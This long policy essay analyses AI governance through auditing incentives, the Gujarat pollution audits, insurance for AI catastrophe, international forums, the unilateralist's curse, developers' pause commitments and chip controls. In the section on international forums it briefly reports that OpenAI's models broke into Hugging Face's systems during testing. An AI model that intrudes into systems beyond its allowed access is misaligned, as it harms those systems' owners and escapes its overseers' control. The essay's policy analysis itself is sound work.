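- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, set high enough to cover honest work.
- Engineering colleges revisited plants unannounced and repeated a random 20 percent of the readings.
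- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to these repeat measurements earned more.

Under the old system, 29 percent of readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut these false readings by about 80 percent. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

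Six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less. Their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, a cut of 28 percent according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The dirtiest plants cut pollution the most, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software that gives officials and auditors no choice over who audits whom.

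This is the best evidence that changing who chooses and pays a checker can make the public safer. It doesn't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They argue that the changes support one another. For example, a higher fee alone would not stop a plant from secretly paying its auditor, and repeat measurements would do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to find work.

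### Applying this to AI evaluators

| Checker | Chosen by | Paid by | Who checks its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating agencies before 2008 | Seller of the securities | Seller | Hardly anyone |
| Boeing's inspectors | Boeing | Boeing | FAA, for part of the work |
| Gujarat's auditors, old system | Plant | Plant | Regulator, rarely |
| Gujarat's auditors, new system | Researchers, at random | Central fund | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings |
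| Evaluators under the EU code | Developer | Developer or donors | AI Office, if it chooses |
| Licensed verifiers, as proposed | Developer, from a list | Developer | Licensing authority |

The current and proposed arrangements for AI look more like Gujarat's old system than its new one. Copying the new system would be fairly simple in principle. The AI Office could keep a list of qualified evaluators, assign one to each model at random, and pay them from a levy on developers. A second evaluator could repeat a fifth of the tests. If each false report independently had a 20 percent chance of being checked, an evaluator who filed ten false reports would have about an 89 percent chance of having at least one checked (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

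Repeating a test should be easier for AI than for pollution, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model, while a factory's emissions change from day to day. But the repeat measurements in Gujarat were close to the true emissions, while rerunning a poor AI test will only reproduce the first result. Back-checks would catch careless or dishonest evaluators, but they would not reveal dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure.

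Random assignment also needs a large pool of evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, whereas only a handful of organizations can examine a frontier model well. If only three were on the list, a developer could try to stay on good terms with all of them. Developers would object to giving secrets to an evaluator they had not chosen, and METR's review of Anthropic depended on the company's consent. The regulator could let a developer reject one evaluator for a stated reason, such as ties to a rival, and could use the levy to help new evaluators start up.

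The Gujarat regulator was also willing to act. In the year before the experiment, it had the water or power cut off at about one in ten of the plants. An honest report to an authority without such powers might have changed little. By this standard, the AI Office is a promising place to try independent evaluators, and the voluntary US testing framework is a weaker one. However, the Gujarat plants were small or medium-sized, and a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars has many more ways to pressure an auditor or a regulator.

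### What insurers cover

Unlike auditors, insurers lose their own money when they underestimate a risk, which in principle makes them strict without any government telling them to be. A company that wants cover first answers questions about its AI systems and may have to let the insurer test them. The insurer then sets a premium, a maximum payout and a list of exclusions. If there is an accident, it pays up to the maximum and charges more the next year.

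Many ordinary business insurance policies were written before generative AI and neither mention nor exclude it. Insurers have begun to add exclusions. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for almost any use of AI.

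Specialist firms, by contrast, offer insurance for AI failures. Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, sells cover for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, arranges insurance for companies' AI agents after having them tested against its own standard. These products mostly protect business users of AI from fairly ordinary failures, such as a chatbot that gives a customer wrong information or an agent that leaks data.

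Frontier developers have more trouble getting insurance. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million in insurance for AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would be small compared with the damage a serious cyberattack could do.

### Pricing a catastrophe

Insurers usually estimate a risk from past losses, and there has been no AI catastrophe. Five years without one are weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if the chance were 45 percent a year, there would be a 5 percent chance of getting through five years safely (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). To show with the same confidence that the annual chance was below 0.1 percent, an insurer would need about 3,000 years without a catastrophe. It would also have to assume that the risk stayed the same, which is false when models improve every few months.

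Insurers can cover a risk that has little history of losses. They have covered satellites and nuclear power stations from early on by relying on engineers' estimates, charging extra for the uncertainty, and limiting what they would pay. But because of that limit, the premium can badly mislead the developer about the danger. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion a year. An insurer that will pay at most $1 billion expects to lose only $1 million a year from such a catastrophe, so its premium will reflect about one ten-thousandth of the expected harm.

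Losses that happen together are also hard to insure. If 1,000 businesses each have a 1 percent chance per year of a $10 million AI accident, their insurer expects claims of $100 million a year. If the accidents are independent, claims will rarely exceed $200 million, so the insurer can hold about that much to pay them. If the businesses all use the same model and a single flaw would cause all the accidents at once, the insurer has a 1 percent chance each year of owing $10 billion. The expected loss is the same, but the insurer needs about fifty times as much capital.

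Insurers might still reduce catastrophic risk indirectly. Poor monitoring can lead to both small and large accidents, so an insurer that demands better monitoring to avoid small claims may also prevent a disaster. This is plausible, but experience with cyber insurance is discouraging. Daniel Woods and Tyler Moore, in *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?* (2020), found that market pressures limited what insurers did to improve their customers' security. An insurer that asks too much can lose customers to one that asks less, much as a strict auditor could in Gujarat.

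Nuclear power offers a more promising model. In 1957, private insurers would cover only $60 million per plant, so Congress added $500 million of government cover and capped the industry's liability. Later reforms replaced most of the government's share with a pool. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance will pay, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute, with a maximum of more than $100 million per reactor. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care how safely the others run their plants.

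Frontier AI developers could form a similar pool, and since there are so few of them, each would have a large stake in its rivals' safety. If ten developers each promised $20 billion, the pool could pay $200 billion, far more than any insurer is likely to offer. That would cover only 2 percent of the damage from a $10 trillion catastrophe. A government that required such a pool would therefore also need the power to stop models whose possible harm far exceeded what the pool could pay.

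## International forums: coordination or forum shopping

A government can stop a model only within its own borders, so it needs another country's cooperation to protect people from a model that country has allowed. In 2026, governments sought such cooperation in at least half a dozen forums, including the UN and direct talks between the United States and China. Several forums may help governments act together, but they also invite forum shopping, in which a government or company chooses the institution most likely to give it what it wants.

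### Seeds, patents and climate

Most research on this question concerns regime complexes, which are sets of overlapping international institutions with no hierarchy among them. Raustiala and Victor (2004), in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, studied the rules on who may own seeds and plant genes. For most of history, anyone could take a plant sample and nobody owned the genes in it. Biotechnology then made the genes valuable, and governments wrote ownership rules in several institutions at once.

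In the dispute over rights to plant genes, developing countries and the United States each chose forums where they had influence. Developing countries dominated the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, and in 1983 they obtained a declaration there that plant genes were the common heritage of mankind. The United States turned to trade talks, where it could offer access to its market in return for patent protection. Developing countries also used the 1992 biodiversity treaty to claim a share of the profits from genetic resources. Mostly the same governments accepted both the trade rules, negotiated by their trade ministries, and the biodiversity rules, negotiated by their environment ministries, even though the two partly contradicted each other.

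Some of the contradictions were deliberate. A government that dislikes a rule can get an incompatible one adopted in another forum, which forces everyone to reopen the question. Raustiala and Victor call this strategic inconsistency. After about a decade of argument over seed banks, governments agreed on a treaty that put 35 food crops and 29 feed crops into a shared pool. Companies that sell products made from the pool must pay part of their profits into a conservation fund. Governments can therefore reconcile conflicting rules without a higher authority, but a decade would be too long to settle a dispute over a dangerous AI model.

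Keohane and Victor (2011), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, argued that a regime complex could have advantages over any politically feasible comprehensive climate regime. Governments differed widely in what they were willing and able to do, and a loose set of institutions could adapt to those differences. They did not claim that a regime complex would be better than an ideal world authority, and they saw little reason to expect emissions to fall fast enough to keep warming below two degrees.

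The Belfer Center's *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, a 2010 summary of the same work, lists six criteria for judging such arrangements, including whether their parts are compatible and whether anyone can hold members to their promises. The climate institutions of the time ranked low on all six. Flexibility was a potential advantage, but according to the summary, scattered institutions can also multiply vetoes and end in gridlock.

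### When a second forum helps

Pratt (2018), in *Race to the Bottom?*, offers an explanation of why overlapping institutions help in some fields and do harm in others. Governments weigh the burden of meeting an institution's standard against the benefit, so the result depends on whether stricter institutions offer greater benefits.

Suppose an AI forum requires ten safety tests on each new model, and membership is worth 12 to any country. The ten tests would cost Country A 10, so it joins, but they would cost Country B 30, so it stays out. If a rival forum then offers the same benefit for two tests, A switches and B joins, and the total falls from ten tests to four.

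The result changes if membership of the strict forum is worth 25, perhaps because foreign buyers trust models that pass its tests. Country A then stays in the strict forum and B joins the lax one, so the total rises from ten tests to twelve.

Pratt found the helpful pattern in election monitoring, where approval from a strict observer is better evidence of a fair election. Creating overlapping monitoring bodies was associated with larger changes in national policy. In development finance, where countries can get similar loans from several banks, overlap had no discernible effect. Neither field showed the race to the bottom that critics fear, but two fields are a small sample.

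Researchers disagree about who gains from having many international forums. Benvenisti and Downs argue that powerful states keep international law fragmented partly on purpose, to preserve their dominance and avoid accountability. Narrow forums make it harder for weaker states to build coalitions across issues. In *The Power and Peril of International Regime Complexity*, Drezner (2009) suggested that complexity may favor the powerful, but conceded that its effects on their strategies were open to debate. The history of seeds supports both views, since the United States got its patent rules but developing countries still reopened the question.

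### Six considerations for a world AI body

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, drew six considerations from the history of international institutions. They chose examples to illustrate each consideration, so the examples show what can happen but not how often.

A central body can hold more political power than several separate ones. World Trade Organization rules are so influential that the drafters of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with them. Environmental governance has no body with equivalent authority. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, for instance, encouraged the use of some potent greenhouse gases for decades before governments agreed in 2016 to phase them down.

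Centralized governance also tends to be more efficient and easier to take part in. Hundreds of environmental agreements each have their own meetings, reports and staff, and poorer countries struggle to keep up with them. AI forums likewise compete for the same few technical experts, and most charities can't afford to attend them all.

Central institutions can be slow and brittle. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 percent cut in tariffs. The trade round that began in 1986 took 91 months to produce a 38 percent cut among 125 parties. At that pace, AI talks that began in December 2026 would end in mid-2034. As examples of brittleness, Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence on the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic, and the International Labour Organization's difficulty in reforming itself in the 1990s.

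A central body also has to choose between wide membership and strict rules. Negotiators put few legal obligations into the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the US president could join without the Senate's approval, but the United States has since left the agreement twice.

Forum shopping can help or hurt. Developed countries moved intellectual property from a UN trade and development body to a specialized agency and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. But campaigners against landmines also changed forums when UN arms talks stalled, which led to the Ottawa Treaty banning the weapons. China, Russia and the United States never joined it, and a treaty on frontier AI would be seriously weaker without the US and China. *The “Thickening” of Global Government* (2007), an earlier essay by Drezner in Cato Unbound, suggests that forum shopping might also improve organizations'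 performance by making them fear losing powerful members.

The last consideration, policy coordination, can also favor either a central body or separate institutions. A central body can prevent conflicting mandates, but separate institutions sometimes converge without one. The 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and many narrower agreements eventually led to the WTO, but not until 1995.

Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body could help, but that a bad one might be worse than fragmentation and hard to replace. They recommended watching existing institutions for signs that they conflict, coordinate or fill gaps.

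### The record since 2020

Governments have not created a world AI agency. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted that they would use several institutions instead. It argued that this suits AI because governments can work on several problems at once, vary who takes part, and begin without a treaty. It also warned of gaps and forum shopping.

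The forums have had little open conflict, mainly because most of their texts are too general to contradict one another. This is only mildly reassuring, because governments in the seed negotiations also used broad wording to hide disagreements that they would have to settle later.

The signs of coordination are mixed. The Paris Call, a November 2026 declaration on AI safety, builds on the G7's earlier work and on company commitments made at a summit in Seoul. It also gives a role to an international network for AI measurement and evaluation. But a forum can easily refer to another's work without coordinating with it. The joint tests by the British and American institutes in late 2024 were better evidence of coordination, but the American center has since stopped publishing its reports.

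International forums have done worst at filling gaps. In 2020, Cihon and colleagues wrote that international law did not clearly cover AI-enabled cyberwarfare or machines that outperform people at every task. A Council of Europe treaty, open for signature since 2024, binds the countries that ratify it, but it focuses on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and excludes national defense. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, no international body had the authority to investigate.

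### What the forums of late 2026 require

| Forum | Who is in | Who is out | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call | Nine governments, including France, Japan and the UK; companies including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI | US, China, Google, Meta | Safety promises, with no penalty for breaking them |
| UN Secretary-General's call | Open to all countries | Nobody yet, as there is nothing to sign | Nothing |
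| Britain's plan for the G20 | G20 members, including the US and China | Most smaller countries | Nothing yet |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | US and China | Everyone else | No published duty to report incidents |

The Paris Call is the most detailed of these. Government.nl's version, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits developers to having ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This commitment covers accidents during testing, like the one at Hugging Face. The signers also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format.

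Other parts are weaker. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves much of the decision to them. The signers recognize the value of sharing information about serious incidents and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". A developer could therefore withhold information about a dangerous accident from foreign governments without clearly violating its commitments.

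The text and the list of signers were still changing after the meeting on November 9. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies. The Dutch version, published the next day, added Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK but dropped the Japanese company Sakana AI. The Canadian version omits "verification" from the urgent priorities, while the Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include it. Without verification, nobody can tell which signers are keeping their promises.

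*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions but the United States did not sign. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacks teeth. The trade-off between breadth and depth could excuse a mild text with many signers, but the Paris Call is mild and still lacks the two leading AI powers. A narrower French declaration on protecting children from AI seems to have attracted dozens of countries, including the United Arab Emirates, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026).

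On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. The UN has the widest membership of any forum, but its Secretary-General can't make governments negotiate.

Britain wants to take international AI norms to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). The UK Prime Minister's Office says the proposed "Manchester Compact" would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The G20 has an advantage over the Paris Call because both the United States and China are members. But it works by consensus, so either country could weaken the text. Its declarations are also not legally binding.

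The United States and China also deal with each other directly. After a summit in September, the US announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. When the two presidents met again in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. An incident channel could still be useful in an emergency if each side uses it and believes what the other says.

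Little of this is forum shopping in the strict sense. Countries shop for something a forum can give them, such as a loan or a patent rule, but the AI forums mostly offer publicity, so a country that dislikes their terms can stay away. One response, based on Pratt's argument, is to make membership of a strict forum more valuable. For example, the governments behind the Paris Call could accept one another's safety tests, so a developer that passed a demanding test in one country would not have to repeat it in the others.

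### What local climate action achieved

Elinor Ostrom argued for starting on climate change without a global treaty, partly because cities, companies and households would benefit directly from much of what they did. For example, people who insulate their homes pay less for heating, and a city with fewer cars has cleaner air. She accepted that global efforts were also a necessary part of the solution.

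Later evidence partly supports her. *Performance determinants show European cities are delivering on climate mitigation* (Hsu et al., 2020) examined more than 1,000 cities that had joined a voluntary pact and found about 60 percent on track to meet their 2020 targets. These cities were also subject to national and European climate laws, so the progress can't be credited to local governments alone.

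A group of northeastern US states provides a clearer test because they capped power plant emissions in 2009, when there was no national cap. *Why Have Greenhouse Emissions in RGGI States Declined?* (Murray and Maniloff, 2015) estimated that the region's emissions would have been about 24 percent higher without the program. However, *Leakage in Regional Environmental Policy* (Fell and Maniloff, 2018) found that some electricity generation had moved to nearby states outside the cap. Risky AI tests could likewise move to places that don't restrict them.

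Companies' promises were harder to rely on. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies with emissions targets for 2020. About 9 percent missed their targets, and another 31 percent stopped reporting on them. Investors and the press reacted little to those that failed. The Paris Call could have the same problem because it also relies on companies to report on themselves.

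Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from about 33 billion tonnes in 2010 to more than 37 billion in 2024. They might have risen further without local action, so Ostrom was probably right that starting early was worthwhile. Keohane and Victor were also right to doubt that a loose set of institutions would cut emissions quickly.

Some AI safety measures also bring local benefits, so states and organizations can adopt them without waiting for a treaty. A state that makes chatbots safer for children mainly protects its own children, and a hospital that limits what its AI agents can access protects its own patients.

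When one country acts to prevent a global catastrophe, most of the benefit goes to other countries. Suppose a safety rule costs the United States 2 units and prevents an expected loss of 10 units worldwide. If losses are proportional to population, the US share of the benefit is about 0.4 units, and the rule isn't worth adopting out of self-interest. If losses are proportional to the size of each economy, the US share is about 2.5 units, and the rule is just worth adopting. A smaller country with a frontier developer would have less reason to act alone under either assumption.

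Measures that bring local benefits as well as reducing wider risks are the best candidates for action without a global agreement. A developer that protects its models from theft guards its own property and also keeps dangerous models away from criminals. Closer monitoring of AI agents can prevent ordinary leaks of customer data as well as more serious break-ins. Delaying a profitable model because of a small chance of catastrophe brings no such local benefit.

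### Commercial AI and military rivalry

Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, argues that a regime complex suits commercial AI but not military AI. Companies, regulators and auditors share some basic aims and meet often to solve specific problems. Military planners work in secret and must guess what their rivals intend. In Max's view, opposing military programs have no common problem to manage, because each side is trying to defeat the other.

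The argument is conceptual and relies heavily on relations between the European Union and Russia, where trade and energy cooperation continued through years of political hostility. Later events weakened that example. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the EU turned to other suppliers, and Russia's share of EU gas imports fell from about 45 percent in 2021 to 19 percent in 2024. Commercial cooperation on AI could also shrink quickly in a serious conflict.

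Cold War history suggests that Max is too pessimistic about cooperation between military rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and agreed in 1972 on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft at sea. In 1987 they agreed to let each other's inspectors verify the destruction of missiles. But these were narrow agreements between two governments, so Max may still be right that a loose collection of forums is a poor way to control military AI. The US–China incident channel is more like the hotline than like a collection of forums.

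Commercial and military AI are also hard to separate, since the same general-purpose model can write business software and help plan a cyberattack. Max describes how governments move technology between the two categories. The United States did so in 2022 when it restricted exports of advanced chips to China for security reasons, and China encourages commercial firms to share their advances with its military. A government that treats a model as a military asset is likely to keep its test results secret. International forums are therefore most likely to lose information about the most capable models, which is the information they need most.

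## One developer can act alone, but restraint needs many

Secrecy about the most capable models matters because one developer can cause a catastrophe that everyone else has agreed to avoid. Preventing it requires every developer capable of building a dangerous system to hold back. If ten developers could build such a system, and each independently had a 95 percent chance of holding back for a year, the chance that all ten would do so would be only about 60 percent (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

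### Best effort, total effort and weakest effort

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) pointed out that the largest or smallest contribution can determine the amount instead. The economist Scott Barrett later applied this distinction to international problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007).

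| What determines the result | Familiar example | AI example | Effect of more participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best effort | Deflecting an asteroid | Discovering and publishing a better safety test | Helps |
| Total effort | Cutting greenhouse gases | Fixing software flaws before AI agents exploit them | Helps |
| Weakest effort | Eradicating smallpox | Not building a system that nobody can control | Adds another way to fail |

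Having many AI companies helps safety research but makes restraint harder. Suppose each of ten companies has a 5 percent chance this year of discovering a valuable safety method and a 5 percent chance of building something catastrophic. There is a 40 percent chance that at least one will discover a method, which all ten can then use, but also a 40 percent chance that at least one will build something catastrophic.

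Experiments on weakest-effort goods, where the smallest contribution sets the amount everyone gets, seem encouraging. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, found that people free ride least on these goods and most on goods where the largest contribution sets the amount. Someone who contributes too little to a weakest-effort good also reduces what they get themselves, and saves only their own contribution.

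An AI developer that keeps going while others hold back could win a huge market, and may not believe it is doing any harm. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that roughly 40 percent of the US stock market depends on hopes for AI, and that American companies and officials fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead. Barrett discusses cases like this separately, as problems of mutual restraint.

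### The unilateralist's curse

Developers might fail to hold back even if they all cared only about the common good. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine several people who could each take a step that affects everyone. Each will act only if they think the step would do more good than harm, but everyone's estimate contains some error. The most optimistic person decides the outcome, because it takes only one person to act. The larger the group, the more likely it is that someone is much too optimistic.

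Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, and in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did. He reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm, but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Suppose five developers are considering a dangerous step, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one takes it is

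1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

Each developer is right nine times out of ten, but the dangerous step still happens 41 percent of the time. Shared blind spots make overlapping checkers less useful, but they slightly weaken the unilateralist's curse. If a fifth of the developers' errors had a shared cause, the chance of the dangerous step would fall to about 35 percent.

The unilateralist's curse is worst when an action's harm is small compared with people's uncertainty about it. Bostrom and colleagues assume that errors in judging the harm follow a bell curve. If the true harm equals one standard deviation of those errors, a single developer mistakes the action for a beneficial one 16 percent of the time, and at least one of four does so about half the time. If the harm is three times as large, the chance that any of five developers makes this mistake is below 1 percent. AI risk is probably closer to the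 first case, because experts disagree widely about it. The model also leaves out the profit that real developers make from going ahead.

### Remedies and objections

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should be less willing to act alone. Developers could start by sharing their evidence and reasoning, but this may not end the disagreement, and some of the evidence may be dangerous to share.

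A developer that can't consult the others could ask what the step is worth if every other developer has judged it harmful. It would then demand stronger evidence before acting. In one example from the paper, a person who alone can act should go ahead if they estimate the action's value at anything above zero, while each of four people able to act should go ahead only if their estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero.

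Developers could also keep their own opinions but let the group decide. With five developers who are each wrong 10 percent of the time, a majority vote would approve the dangerous step in less than 1 percent of cases. Even letting one arbitrary member decide for everyone would cut the risk from 41 percent to 10 percent. In a precedent from biology, a large group of American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The moratorium held until scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed on safety guidelines.

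A vote among AI developers would leave out the public, which bears most of the risk. It would also leave out companies that had decided not to develop the dangerous capability, so the voters would lean toward going ahead. Deferring to the law avoids these problems within one country, but Bostrom and colleagues warn that it recreates the unilateralist's curse between countries, because the most optimistic government is the most likely to allow development.

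The main objection is that progress has often depended on people who ignored the majority. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses the 2016 paper's concession that history may not support its principle. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember lone actors' successes better than their failures, and that past societies may have been too hostile to dissent for other reasons.

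The objection is even weaker for catastrophic AI risk, since nobody could learn from the failure. Ellsberg's case supports letting employees reveal a danger against their company's wishes, but not letting a company create a danger that everyone else opposes.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that the curse doesn't affect rational people who allow for their own fallibility in the way described above. This is true in theory, but to make that allowance a developer would need to know roughly how many others had considered and rejected the same step, which companies usually keep secret.

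### Brakes and escape routes

The same arithmetic can produce too much restraint. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. If any of five regulators could block an AI system that finds new medicines, and each had a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, the public would have a 41 percent chance of losing a useful system. Overlapping safeguards have the same problem, because each one adds another chance of a false alarm.

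Adding regulators can therefore increase restraint if they oversee the same developer, since each may stop a dangerous project, or reduce it if they cover separate jurisdictions, since the developer has more places to seek approval. The table is based on three assumptions: each regulator independently approves 10 percent of the dangerous projects it sees, any regulator can block a project in its own country, and a developer can work in any country that allows the project.

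| Arrangement | Chance that a dangerous project goes ahead |
|---|---|
| One country with one regulator | 10% |
| One country with three regulators | 0.1% |
| Three countries with one regulator each | 27% |
| Three countries, one with three regulators and two with one each | 19% |
| Three countries with three regulators each | 0.3% |
| Any of these, plus a country with no regulator | 100% |

Adding two regulators to a country that has one greatly reduces the risk if the project can happen only there. If the project could also happen in two other countries, the same change reduces the risk only from 27 percent to 19 percent. A safety-minded government in that position would do better to persuade the other countries to regulate than to add a fourth regulator at home.

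An authority can restrict one activity yet leave developers a way around restrictions on another. State AI laws, for example, add checks on sales but may not reach tests that a developer moves elsewhere. Arguments for polycentric governance based on redundancy therefore don't automatically apply to the whole world.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers know that their own restraint may achieve little if others carry on, and some have written this into their safety frameworks. Anthropic committed in the first version of its policy, in 2023, to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company dropped this commitment in February 2026. One executive explained that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to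 Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, gives the reasoning in more detail. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." Careful developers would also lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. An appendix describes what it will do in response to its rivals:

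| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead in building a highly capable model | To delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is no longer significant |
| All rivals with such models have strong safeguards | To match or exceed them, and to delay if necessary |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
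| A careless rival is level or ahead | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations not covered |

Anthropic has promised to delay when it would lose relatively little by doing so, either because nobody is close behind or because everyone else is being careful too. It has made no such promise for a close race against a careless rival, when the pressure to neglect safety is greatest. Even its existing promises require clear or strong evidence about its rivals, and it admits that it often won't have enough information.

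In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. In May 2026, OpenAI said the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

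OpenAI's conditions are sensible, but the company decides whether it has met them. If several developers adopt such clauses, each can cite another's weak safeguards as a reason to weaken its own. California's law also gives large developers a self-interested reason to keep their promises flexible, because the state can fine them for breaking their own frameworks.

Some defenders of Anthropic's change say the old promise was never absolute. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at the company, says that earlier versions of the policy already warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post found it odd to read a promise to delay "if needed" to mean that Anthropic would delay only if others did.

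Critics also say that developers treat their rivals' speed as outside their control, even though developers are partly responsible for it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic induces others to race by racing to build superintelligence itself. If so, a company that speeds up because of its rivals gives them a reason to speed up too.

A developer can pause alone, as two recent cases show. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some AI development for two weeks, its first such pause for safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's framework required a pause because an unreleased model called Astra had reached the "critical" level of cybersecurity risk. On November 30, Anthropic said it had delayed the main training of its next model until at least January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic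 CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using that model to improve future ones.

These steps may not delay AI progress much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that Anthropic's training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues during the delay. The 14-day wait, if maintained throughout a period of rapid progress, would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks. These estimates are medians from one group's model, with wide uncertainty.

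A joint pause could last longer, since no participant would fall behind the others. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four largest AI companies endorsed a slower pace on the same day in September. But agreeing on a slower pace is much harder than endorsing one. According to Lawfare, a company that pauses on its own faces little risk under American competition law, which mainly targets agreements, while the legal risk of a joint pause depends on how binding it is. A law requiring every developer to pause would remove much of this difficulty, at least within the United States.

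### Control of chips

Restraint would be easier if fewer parties had to agree to it. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands sells. A handful of governments could therefore deny most of the world the chips needed to train a frontier model, without needing every country to agree not to build one.

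Export controls work only while the things they restrict are still scarce. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, the numbers that make it work. A government can't recall those copies, though it can still restrict the chips needed to train the next model.

Chip controls also weaken as developers learn to get the same results with fewer chips. Suppose a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today, and better methods cut that number by two-thirds each year. After four years, about 1,200 chips would be enough, and many more organizations could obtain that many. The controls would have given people time, which is useful only if they use it to make AI safer or reach a broader agreement.

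Export controls on chips restrain only the countries that can't get them. American developers still can, so the United States would need separate rules for its own companies. Withholding chips also gives China a reason to build its own supply chain, which would eventually make the controls ineffective. Anthropic's chief executive nevertheless wants to keep the controls while seeking an agreement with China. The controls could help in negotiations if the United States were willing to relax them in return for Chinese restraint that it could verify.

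### Starting with a few

An agreement among some developers can be worth having even if others don't join. Suppose four of the five developers in the earlier example agree to take a step only if at least three of them judge it safe, while the fifth decides alone. The chance that someone takes the dangerous step falls from 41 percent to about 10 percent, and almost all of the remaining risk comes from the fifth developer.

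This works only if the outsider is trying to be careful and sometimes gets it wrong. If the outsider is determined to go ahead, the agreement only delays the danger until the outsider catches up. How much it helps to start with a few developers then depends on how far ahead they are and how long the safety work will take.

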